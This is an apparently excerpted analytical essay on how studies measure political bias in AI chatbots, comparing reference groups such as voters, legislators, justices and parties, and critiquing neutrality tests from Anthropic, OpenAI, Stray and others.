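The measures are also an unrepresentative sample of political issues. In Switzerland, constitutional amendments go to a vote automatically, but an ordinary law does so only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures. Citizens can also propose constitutional amendments. The ballot therefore over-represents laws that somebody disliked enough to challenge and ideas that parliament hadn't adopted. Since a challenged law has already won a majority in parliament, parties near the centre will often have supported it, which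 may be another reason agreement peaked there.

The American study is also limited because Puglisi and Snyder could label only about a fifth of the roughly 2,300 propositions in their data. On the rest, too few interest groups took a position or the groups didn't split along left–right lines. California supplied half of the endorsements behind the main result, though they report separate figures for the other states, where the average was 0.03. They can't say how newspapers compare with voters on issues that never reached a ballot.

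## How the verdict changes with the reference group

Ballots let an evaluator compare a chatbot with voters, but many studies use politicians, judges or parties instead. A chatbot can be in the middle of one group and well to the left of another. However, these groups rarely answer the same questions, so an evaluator can easily attribute a shift in the chatbot's position to the choice of group when the questions caused it.

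### Congress, the Supreme Court and voters

The clearest example comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who compared largely the same models with three American groups.

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,327 members since 2007 | 16 justices since 2006 | about 60,000 survey respondents in 2022 |
| Items | 1,221 bills | 1,749 cases | 46 CES questions |
| Models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
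| Role in the prompt | Member of the House | Supreme Court judge | US voter |
| Scaling method | W-NOMINATE | Item response model | Principal components analysis |
| Position of the models | Mostly between the parties | Moderate or liberal | All on the Democratic side |

W-NOMINATE, a standard program for estimating legislators' ideal points from their recorded votes, placed the legislators and models on two dimensions. The first separates Democrats from Republicans almost completely, and the models are spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. Hardly any legislators are in that gap, so a model there is moderate for Congress but unlike almost all of its members.

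The second dimension usually reflects civil rights and social justice, and Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models are liberal on it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their description of the chart, which puts conservative attitudes at the top and most models well above the Republicans. The result on the first dimension is safer to rely on.

Among the justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito are furthest right, with John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy slightly to their left. Every model is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. The models nearest the centre include GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, while a few small models are to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. Aldahoul and colleagues describe most models as quite moderate compared with the justices.

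They also found that most models agree about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans. This is weaker evidence of moderation than it seems, because many cases are decided unanimously, and a model that agrees with one group of justices in such a case also agrees with the other. Individual justices' votes are not recorded for 305 of the cases, so those cases can only be used to compare models with each other.

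Compared with voters, all 41 models score on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B are further left than the average strong Democrat. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. The choice of zero matters even when voters are the only reference group. In the worked example, changing it moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to the other side.

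### Separating the group from the questions

Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the different results to both the comparison group and the measurement strategy. Changing only the comparison group shifts every chatbot's score on a given scale by the same amount, so it can change which chatbots count as left-leaning but not their order.

In Aldahoul and colleagues' results, the order does change:

| Model | On bills | On court cases | On survey questions |
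|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | Among the most conservative models | Among the nearest to the centre | Among the most liberal models |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | Among the most liberal models | Not singled out | Among the most conservative models |

No choice of zero can produce this reversal, so the items, the roles or the scaling methods must have contributed to it.

The items are a likely cause. A survey question about banning assault rifles makes its political direction clear, but the title of a bill or the summary of a court case often doesn't. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that this is why the models' votes on bills and cases split about evenly between the two parties' majority positions. The median variance of 0.99 for court cases fits an even split, but the 0.66 for bills corresponds, by the earlier formula, to a split of about 79% to 21%. Mixed votes could therefore explain much of the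 models' moderation relative to the justices, but less of it relative to Congress.

The role a model is asked to play may matter too. A model playing a legislator might vote for a bill because most bills that reach the floor pass, and one playing a judge might try to follow precedent. The prompt checks described earlier used survey questions, so they are weak evidence about these two roles, though they did suggest that GLM 5 Turbo's position among voters may depend on its role.

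An evaluator could separate these effects by giving each model both the bills and the survey questions, once in the role of a legislator and once in the role of a voter. The items explain the reversal if GLM 5 Turbo is conservative on bills in both roles, and the role explains it if the model becomes liberal on bills when it plays a voter.

To isolate the effect of the reference group, an evaluator needs voters and legislators who have answered the same items. Bafumi and Herron's survey, which asked voters about real bills, shows that this is possible. The evaluator could then measure how far one set of chatbot answers is from the median voter and from the median legislator. Any difference between the two scores would come from the choice of group alone.

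### The same dispute about newspapers

Researchers who study the press ran into this problem earlier. In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), the political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo measured how far American news outlets lean by comparing them with members of Congress. They counted how often each outlet cited various think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups.

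Members of Congress already had scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal organisation that records how often each member votes for the liberal side. *A Measure of Media Bias* uses an example with two think tanks to show how it scores newspapers. If the New York Times cites one think tank twice as often as the other, it gets the typical ADA score of members who cite the two in the same ratio.

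Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the centre. The exceptions were the Washington Times and Fox News' Special Report. According to Nyhan (2005), the study defined the centre as the average ADA score in Congress, 50.1, and used it as a proxy for the average American voter, after correcting for the Senate's over-representation of small states and the District of Columbia's lack of representation.

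Those corrections account for how many people each member represents, but members can also be more liberal or more conservative than the people who elect them, as Bafumi and Herron later found in the House. The press study overstated the outlets' leftward lean if voters at the time were to the left of Congress, and understated it if they were to the right.

Another objection, from Nyhan, is that the method assumes an unbiased press would cite think tanks as members of Congress do. A politician usually quotes a think tank to support an argument, but a reporter may quote one because it has the best data or returns calls quickly. If the more useful experts work at liberal organisations, a reporter who chooses them for their expertise will look liberal. Gelman (2011), in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, called the study interesting but was not convinced that it measured an absolute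 level of bias. The citations are better evidence that one outlet is to the left of another than that either is to the left of voters.

The same scores also support a milder verdict. In Newswatch's *Media bias is real, finds UCLA political scientist* (2005), Milyo described the major outlets as "quite moderate compared to members of Congress", though he said nearly all of them lean left. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* notes that the finding of moderation received much less attention. The two verdicts are compatible. If Democrats in Congress average 85, Republicans average 15 and an outlet scores 70, the outlet is 20 points to the left of the centre at 50, but the average member of either party is 35 points from the centre.

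Groseclose's later book moved the reference point much further. In Gelman's summary, its main conclusion is that without media bias the average American voter would be at about 25 on a scale from 0 (right-wing Republican) to 100 (left-wing Democrat). Measured from there, an outlet at 50 leans left by 25 points, even though it matches the actual average voter. Newspapers might influence voters, as the earlier calculation about endorsements allowed, but nobody can survey the voters of a country without media bias. This reference point therefore depends entirely on the estimate of how much the media have changed people's minds.

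In 2008 Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn used the Supreme Court as the reference group instead. They collected more than 1,500 editorials in which 25 large newspapers took sides on 495 cases decided between 1994 and 2004. They treated each editorial like a justice's vote and used an item response model to place newspapers and justices on one scale. Many of the newspapers were near the centre of the Court.

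This doesn't contradict Groseclose and Milyo, because the material differs as well as the reference group. A newspaper can lean differently in its editorials than in the citations in its news reports. Editors also choose which cases to write about, and if they comment only on those they feel strongly about, their newspaper may look more partisan than it would if they had to vote on every case. A newspaper in the middle of the nine justices could also be to the left or right of the median voter. Puglisi and Snyder compared newspapers with voters on ballot propositions and found an average difference close to zero, but they used another set of issues.

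### Swedish parties

Many European studies compare chatbots with parties, which publish positions on a long list of issues before each election. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* used 107 proposals, most of them from Swedish websites that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a press release, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). This produced 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or about 148,000 in all.

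The party comparison uses only the neutral prompts and the 97 proposals on which all eight parties in parliament had a known position. A text that argues only for a proposal scores +2, and one that argues only against it scores −2. The parties score −2, −1, +1 or +2. The table shows the mean absolute distance between three of the models and five of the parties, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
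|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. After correcting for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented this as models usually placing themselves in the middle of Swedish politics. But the lack of a significant difference in distance doesn't show that a model is in the middle.

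Balanced texts make the distances harder to interpret. A model that wrote a balanced text every time would score 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, between 1 and 2, whichever side the party took. The closest party would be the one that most often chose the milder "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its distances may reflect how firmly the parties answered more than how well it matches their politics.

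The wording of the tasks also complicates the verdict, because an instruction to write an argumentative essay about a proposal seems to produce a text in favour of it. No model mostly opposed any of the proposals when the framing was neutral. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. When a model writes in favour of both left-wing and right-wing proposals, the scores cancel out, and the model ends up a similar distance from every party.

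Grok's answers followed political lines more closely. It averaged −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal, both conservative positions. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22, compared with −0.03 for the other five models. It was also more supportive of deporting people for minor offences and of life sentences for teenagers.

The Washington Post tested the same version of Grok in English, and The Decoder reports that it gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. The Swedish study found Grok to the right of other models, while the Post found it to the left of an even balance, so both results can be true. The Swedish study also mentions American work with a similar design in which all models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. It suggests that this is partly because Sweden is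 generally further left than the United States, for example on taxes and welfare. If so, a text in favour of public healthcare could be left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Sweden. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies can't confirm it because they used different issues.

### The German parliament and the Danish candidate test

In Germany, millions of people use the Wahl-O-Mat, a website from the Federal Agency for Civic Education that compares their answers with those of the parties. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the site's 38 statements to several open models, all now old, which could answer yes, neutral or no. Giving the same answer as a party counts as full agreement, differing by one step as half, and giving the opposite answer as none.

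The researchers then built an imaginary parliament for each model, giving more seats to the parties it agreed with more. They assigned each of the five parties a number based on where it sits in the Bundestag, from −1 for the Left to +1 for the far-right AfD, and averaged these numbers over the seats. All models scored left of zero. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left, and the largest averaged 22%.

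Zero on this scale is the position of the Greens, because they are the third of the five parties. Exler and colleagues themselves describe the Greens as centre-left. They also report that the real Bundestag scores 37% to the right on the same scale. The seats won in the 2025 election allow a check:

| Party | Position | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | −1 | 64 |
| SPD | −0.5 | 120 |
| Greens | 0 | 85 |
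| CDU/CSU | +0.5 | 208 |
| AfD | +1 | 152 |

The formula gives (−64 − 60 + 0 + 104 + 152) / 629, or 21% to the right instead of 37%. On either figure, Germany's elected parliament leans right by the same standard by which the models lean left. The middle seat belongs to the CDU/CSU, so the median member is at +0.5.

The imaginary parliaments make it unfair to compare a model's score directly with the median member's position, so a model at −0.22 is not necessarily 0.72 to the left of that member. Suppose seats are proportional to agreement, and a model copies every answer of the CDU/CSU. If it agrees with that party 100% of the time and with the AfD 65%, the SPD 55%, the Greens 45% and the Left 35%, it would score only about +0.18, because even the parties it disagrees with most often receive seats. A fair comparison would put each party's own answers through the formula and measure the models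 from the CDU/CSU's result. The models would probably still be on the left, but by much less than 0.72.

A Danish study found a similar pattern in newer models, using data from February and March 2026. The University of Copenhagen summarises the results in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). The researchers gave models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families the statements from tests that match Danish voters with candidates, then mapped the answers on economic and libertarian–authoritarian dimensions. All the models were at the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

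The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some chatbots never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The reference point in this experiment is the user's own position. A left–right average could miss this bias altogether, because the favoured parties are on the left, in the centre and on the right, and their positions could average out near the middle even while a Venstre supporter is repeatedly told to choose a different party.

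### GPT-4 as the average American

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) compared GPT-4 directly with the public. They had it answer a Pew quiz 200 times as an average American. They then compared its average answers to 19 questions with those of Pew's survey respondents, after converting every answer to a scale from 0 to 1.

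The researchers estimated how closely each set of averages followed the answers of left-wing Americans, whom they defined by warm feelings towards Joe Biden and cold ones towards Donald Trump. If L is the average left-wing answer to a question, the fitted lines are:

GPT-4's average American: 0.032 + 0.752 × L

Real average American: 0.240 + 0.447 × L

On a question where left-wing Americans average 0, the lines predict about 0.03 for GPT-4's version of the public and 0.24 for the real public. Where left-wing Americans average 1, they predict 0.78 and 0.69. GPT-4's version is closer to left-wing Americans at both ends. But the real public's answers also follow left-wing answers more closely than right-wing ones, so a researcher who tested only GPT-4 could have mistaken part of the public's own pattern for bias.

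With only 19 questions, the estimates are imprecise. The slopes have standard errors of 0.16 and 0.07. If those errors are independent, the slopes differ by about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reference is also an average, which can differ from the median answer.

The role prompt also limits what the result means. GPT-4 had to predict what an average American would choose, so the test measures how accurate those predictions are. When Motoki and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the quiz's themes, those from the average perspective were closer to the left-wing ones on most themes, but closer to the right-wing ones on American military supremacy.

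### National and local medians

All the American comparisons so far use one reference point for the whole country, but Americans elect their representatives in states and districts with very different medians. A test before the 2026 midterm elections shows why this matters. On 21 October, a research team called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and for governor, and instructed them to name one candidate and not to evade the question. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the results from the team's published data.

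| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those for the favoured party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Share of all answers for that party | 75% | 66% |

The test is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found hardly any outright recommendations in real ChatGPT accounts. Grok's choices also depended on the set-up. When the team turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens (units of text) that the team had not written and could not see.

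Still, the two models' choices are too lopsided for a chatbot at the national median that picks the nearer candidate. Suppose the national median is 50 on a left-right scale. Such a chatbot would choose a Democrat at 35 over a Republican at 70, but a Republican at 60 over a Democrat at 25. Its choices across districts should be mixed unless one party's candidates are nearly always closer to the middle. Either these models are far from the national median or they choose by something other than distance, such as the party label or the sources their searches return.

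A chatbot that followed local medians would also make mixed choices, but different ones. In a race between two candidates, the median voter's choice is the winner. Suppose Republicans win six of ten districts. A chatbot that always recommends Democrats agrees with the local median voter in four districts, one that always recommends Republicans agrees in six, and one that tosses a coin agrees in about five. Only a chatbot that recommends each district's winner agrees in all ten, and it recommends Democrats 40% of the time. A chatbot that recommends Democrats in four of the six Republican districts and nowhere else also recommends them 40% of the time, but it agrees with the local median voter in only two districts.

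The share of Democratic recommendations therefore can't show how well a chatbot matches local voters. An evaluator would have to compare the recommendations with the result of each race. But recommending the likely winner everywhere would be strange advice, since it would tell the minority in every district to vote against their own views. Local medians are more useful for policy questions. A position on gun control that is close to the national median can be to the left of the median voter in Wyoming and to the right of the median voter in Massachusetts. Similarly, one newspaper in the ballot study was on one side of its state's median and on the other side of its county's. For a chatbot with users in every state, the national median is the natural main reference, and scores against a few very different states would show how much the verdict depends on the reference group.

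The table lists the reference and the items behind each verdict in this section.

| Study | Reference | Items | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Members of Congress | 1,221 bills | Models mostly between the parties |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases | Most models moderate, all left of Roberts and Kennedy |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Voters | 46 survey questions | All models on the Democratic side |
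| Groseclose and Milyo | Average member of Congress, standing in for the average voter | Citations of think tanks | 18 of 20 news outlets left of centre |
| Ho and Quinn | Supreme Court justices | Editorials on 495 cases | Many newspapers near the centre |
| *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* | Eight Swedish parties | 97 proposals | No party significantly closest |
| Exler and colleagues | Middle party in the Bundestag's seating order | 38 statements | All models left of centre |
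| University of Copenhagen | Centre of a two-dimensional map | Statements from candidate tests | Models at the centre or left of it |
| Motoki and colleagues | Average survey respondent | 19 questions | GPT-4's average American too far left |
| Convovo, as reported by 林 | Even split between the parties | 479 races | GPT chose Democrats, Grok chose Republicans |

Only two of these studies, Aldahoul et al. and Motoki et al., compare models with voters' own answers, and both use averages for their main comparison. Only Aldahoul et al. include the median voter's position, in their separate issue scores.

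## Tests of neutrality that use no median

AI companies and several research teams test neutrality without estimating what voters want. Some compare how a chatbot treats two political sides, and others collect people's reactions to its answers. These tests avoid most of the scaling problems described so far. But each test still treats a score of zero as neutral, and a chatbot can score zero on one test and far from zero on another.

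### Equal treatment

A paired-prompt test sends a chatbot two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. One request might be for a persuasive essay about the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for one about the Republicans'. Other pairs are requests for funny stories, research evidence or the model's opinion.

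Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Its main measure was even-handedness, meaning that both replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the model being tested refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
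| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own, with instructions to be even-handed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own, with instructions to be even-handed |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because only Claude had instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness with no system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Later the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than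 Opus 5. Scores this close to 100% leave the test little room to separate the best models.

A model counts as neutral on this test when its two replies in a pair are equally good. The test requires no data about voters, so the model must put as much effort into a policy with 20% support as into one with 80%. That seems right for essays but less clearly right for requests about research, because the evidence may be stronger on one side and a model could lose points for reporting this accurately.

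The scores also don't show which side got the worse replies when a model treated the two sides unequally, which a model at 89% did in roughly one pair in nine. The measure of how often a model acknowledges opposing views has the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46% of its replies, but a model that added a counterargument to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would reach 50%.

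To check Claude's grading, Anthropic repeated part of it with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

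OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. The five versions run from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
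- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing without a good reason

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral prompts and more on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative prompts.

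OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political ones could show such signs.

A score of 0 means that an answer has none of the five faults, as OpenAI defines them in its rules for how its models should behave. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate those rules didn't score 0. OpenAI trains the model being tested, defines what a score of 0 means, and uses its own model to grade the answers.

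### Perceived slant

Another approach leaves the judgement to the public. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements about which way the answers leaned.

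On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a later run with models released by late summer 2025, in which every major model except Gemini came out as noticeably left-leaning and Grok leaned furthest left.

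The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Respondents then saw less slant, rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model. The new answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". On the death penalty, the answer from a Google model prompted this way included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided. Most Americans support the death penalty, so an answer at the median voter's position would have favoured keeping it.

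An answer scores zero in this test when raters, on average, see it as unslanted, so the zero depends on who the raters are. Suppose −1 means slanted towards the Democrats and +1 means slanted towards the Republicans, and that Democrats give an answer an average of +0.1 while Republicans give it −0.3. A panel with equal numbers of each gives it −0.1, which is a lean towards the Democrats. A panel with 80% Democrats gives it 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = +0.02, which is a very slight lean towards the Republicans.

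The mix of raters matters less when both parties see the same slant, because changing the mix then changes the size of the slant but not its direction. In the late-summer run, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, so that finding is fairly secure for those three, at least among American raters. Raters in Sweden might place the same answers elsewhere on the political spectrum.

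Measuring perceived slant can also favor answers that say very little, because an answer can avoid seeming slanted by avoiding the question. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more. Gemini left it to the user to decide, and Google quickly corrected this.

Hall objects to the companies' evaluations, arguing that language models often disagree with people about which answers are biased. This is a serious problem for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests. Agreement between Claude and GPT-5 as graders doesn't solve it, because two models can agree with each other and still differ from the public. However, the tests also differ in what they measure, since a reader who sees one essay can judge whether it is slanted but not whether the model would have written an equally good essay for the other side.

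### Equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides.

Stray first rejects another possible definition of neutrality, that a neutral chatbot never changes anyone's political views. In a 2024 experiment he cites, conversations with several chatbots made people of every political orientation more likely to say they would vote for Biden. A developer could train a chatbot to have no such effect, but the chatbot would then have to withhold good arguments and relevant facts from users, since these sometimes change people's minds.

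Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval on each side, from 0 to 1. To choose an answer, the evaluator first discards any answer for which another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the evaluator picks the one with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose seven of ten voters want a carbon tax of 50 dollars a tonne and three want no tax. The median voter wants 50 dollars. A chatbot could give any of five answers:

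| Answer | Approval among the seven | Approval among the three | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 50 dollars | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Recommends 25 dollars | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| Makes the case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Declines to answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Recommends no tax | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | Yes |

Recommending 25 dollars and declining to answer both have a difference of 0, but both sides prefer the answer that makes the case for each side, so equal approval selects it. A median test favours recommending 50 dollars, as does average approval across all ten voters, though only by 0.68 to 0.67.

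Equal approval does not depend on the size of each side. If three of the seven supporters changed their minds, six voters would want no tax and the median would fall from 50 dollars to 0. The answer chosen under equal approval would stay the same as long as each side's approval of each answer did not change.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray and colleagues, tests the idea on 20 US issues. For each issue, it divides people into two sides by their answer to one survey question and uses ten questions adapted from Reddit posts as prompts. Five models answered normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it.

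The table shows average approval on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue, and how often each type of answer was on the frontier.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
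| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

The gap in approval between the two sides was similarly small for Grok's normal answers and GPT-5.4's balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. A small gap is therefore not enough to pass this test. The balanced answer was the choice under equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type was the choice on more than 15%.

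Average approval was only slightly lower for balanced answers (just under 0.70) than for answers that argued only for the reader's own side (about 0.75). The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where approval among conservatives fell by 26%. The researchers attribute this to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that there were not two sides to consider.

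The results are good evidence that opponents on an issue can like the same answer. They don't show that two short paragraphs are the best format, because the researchers compared only eight types of answer. The study's main results use agreement with "I approve of this AI response", whereas Stray originally proposed asking whether an answer fairly includes the reader's view. The two kinds of rating are strongly correlated, but fairness ratings fell by at most 2% between one-sided and balanced answers, so how much balance lowers ratings depends on the wording of the question.

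One advantage of equal approval over the overall median is that it needs no left–right scale. Such a scale would give little weight to issues such as labour unions and the death penalty, because opinions on both were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide in the study's data.

### Matching the spread of opinion

A chatbot could also reproduce the whole distribution of public views instead of the median view. If 30% of people want more immigration, 40% want the present level and 30% want less, its answers over many runs would split in the same proportions.

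Santurkar and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using US opinion surveys. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. They found that the gap between models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

In the immigration example, the distance is the average number of steps that answers have to move along the scale of "more", "present level" and "less".

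| Chatbot | More | Present level | Less | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Always gives the median answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Alternates between the extremes | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Answers at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Matches the public | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |

The chatbot that always gives the median answer scores worse than one that never gives it. Random answers score almost perfectly, so an evaluator needs to include questions on which public opinion is lopsided. A perfect score may also be of little use to someone who asks only once, since they have a 30% chance of being told that immigration should rise and a 30% chance of being told that it should fall.

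Researchers have since trained models to predict such distributions, which is useful for simulating surveys. But as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out, researchers in this area don't argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. A model that matches this distribution is representative in roughly the way a good sample is.

A newer approach measures how many of the perspectives in the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable, appear in a single answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) tested it with 1,208 people. This approach suits a user who asks only once. But adding perspectives always improves the score, even when the answer becomes too long to read comfortably or when including one group's view makes another group like the answer less.

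### Passing one test and failing another

Two hypothetical chatbots illustrate how much the median test and equal treatment can differ. Suppose the median voter takes the left-wing side on six of ten yes/no issues and the right-wing side on the other four. If left-wing answers score −1 and right-wing answers score +1, the median voter averages −0.2.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| When it has to choose | Takes the majority's side on all ten issues | Takes the left-wing side on all ten issues |
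| When a user requests an essay | Writes 600 words for the majority's side and three sentences for the other | Writes 600 equally good words for either side |
| Signed distance from the median voter | 0 | −0.8 |
| Even-handed pairs of essays | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Chatbot A matches the median voter perfectly but fails every pair of essays. Its failures favour the left on six issues and the right on four, so it is biased towards majorities more than towards a party. Chatbot B is far to the left of the median voter, but it helps a conservative with a speech as much as it helps a liberal. It could still lose points on Anthropic's test if it gave its own views, because some of the pairs ask for an opinion.

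Real chatbots look more like B. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with voters and placed every model on the Democratic side. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, four of the six models scored above 90% for even-handedness. The two studies used different versions, but one model could plausibly produce both results, because a company can train a model to help both sides equally without changing which side it picks in a forced choice.

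OpenAI's test can penalise a chatbot for agreeing with the median voter. A chatbot that says it personally supports the death penalty takes the majority position, but OpenAI's rubric counts this as bias because the chatbot presents a political opinion as its own.

The tests also give conflicting results for particular companies. Anthropic gave Grok 4 a score of 96% for even-handedness, Hall's respondents rated Grok as the most left-leaning major model, and Grok 4.1 received almost equal approval from both sides. The versions and prompts differed, which may explain part of this. The results for Google and OpenAI are more consistent. Google's models were more even-handed than OpenAI's, were perceived as less slanted, and had a smaller gap in approval between the two sides. Each test defines neutrality differently, so a ranking that holds in all three is stronger evidence than any one score.

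### Where a median comes in unannounced

A test based on two sides still needs someone to choose the sides, and that choice often depends on where public opinion is. Suppose an evaluator pairs a carbon tax of 50 dollars with no tax. The midpoint is 25 dollars. If the pair is 50 and 100 dollars, the midpoint is 75. A model can treat both sides equally with either pair, but only the first pair includes the position of people who want no tax. To choose a pair that is fair to the public, the evaluator has to know roughly where the middle of public opinion is.

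*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* focuses on the issues that divide Americans most. When a question splits the public almost evenly, the boundary between the two sides is close to the median voter. Balancing the two sides then means balancing around the median voter, without calculating a median.

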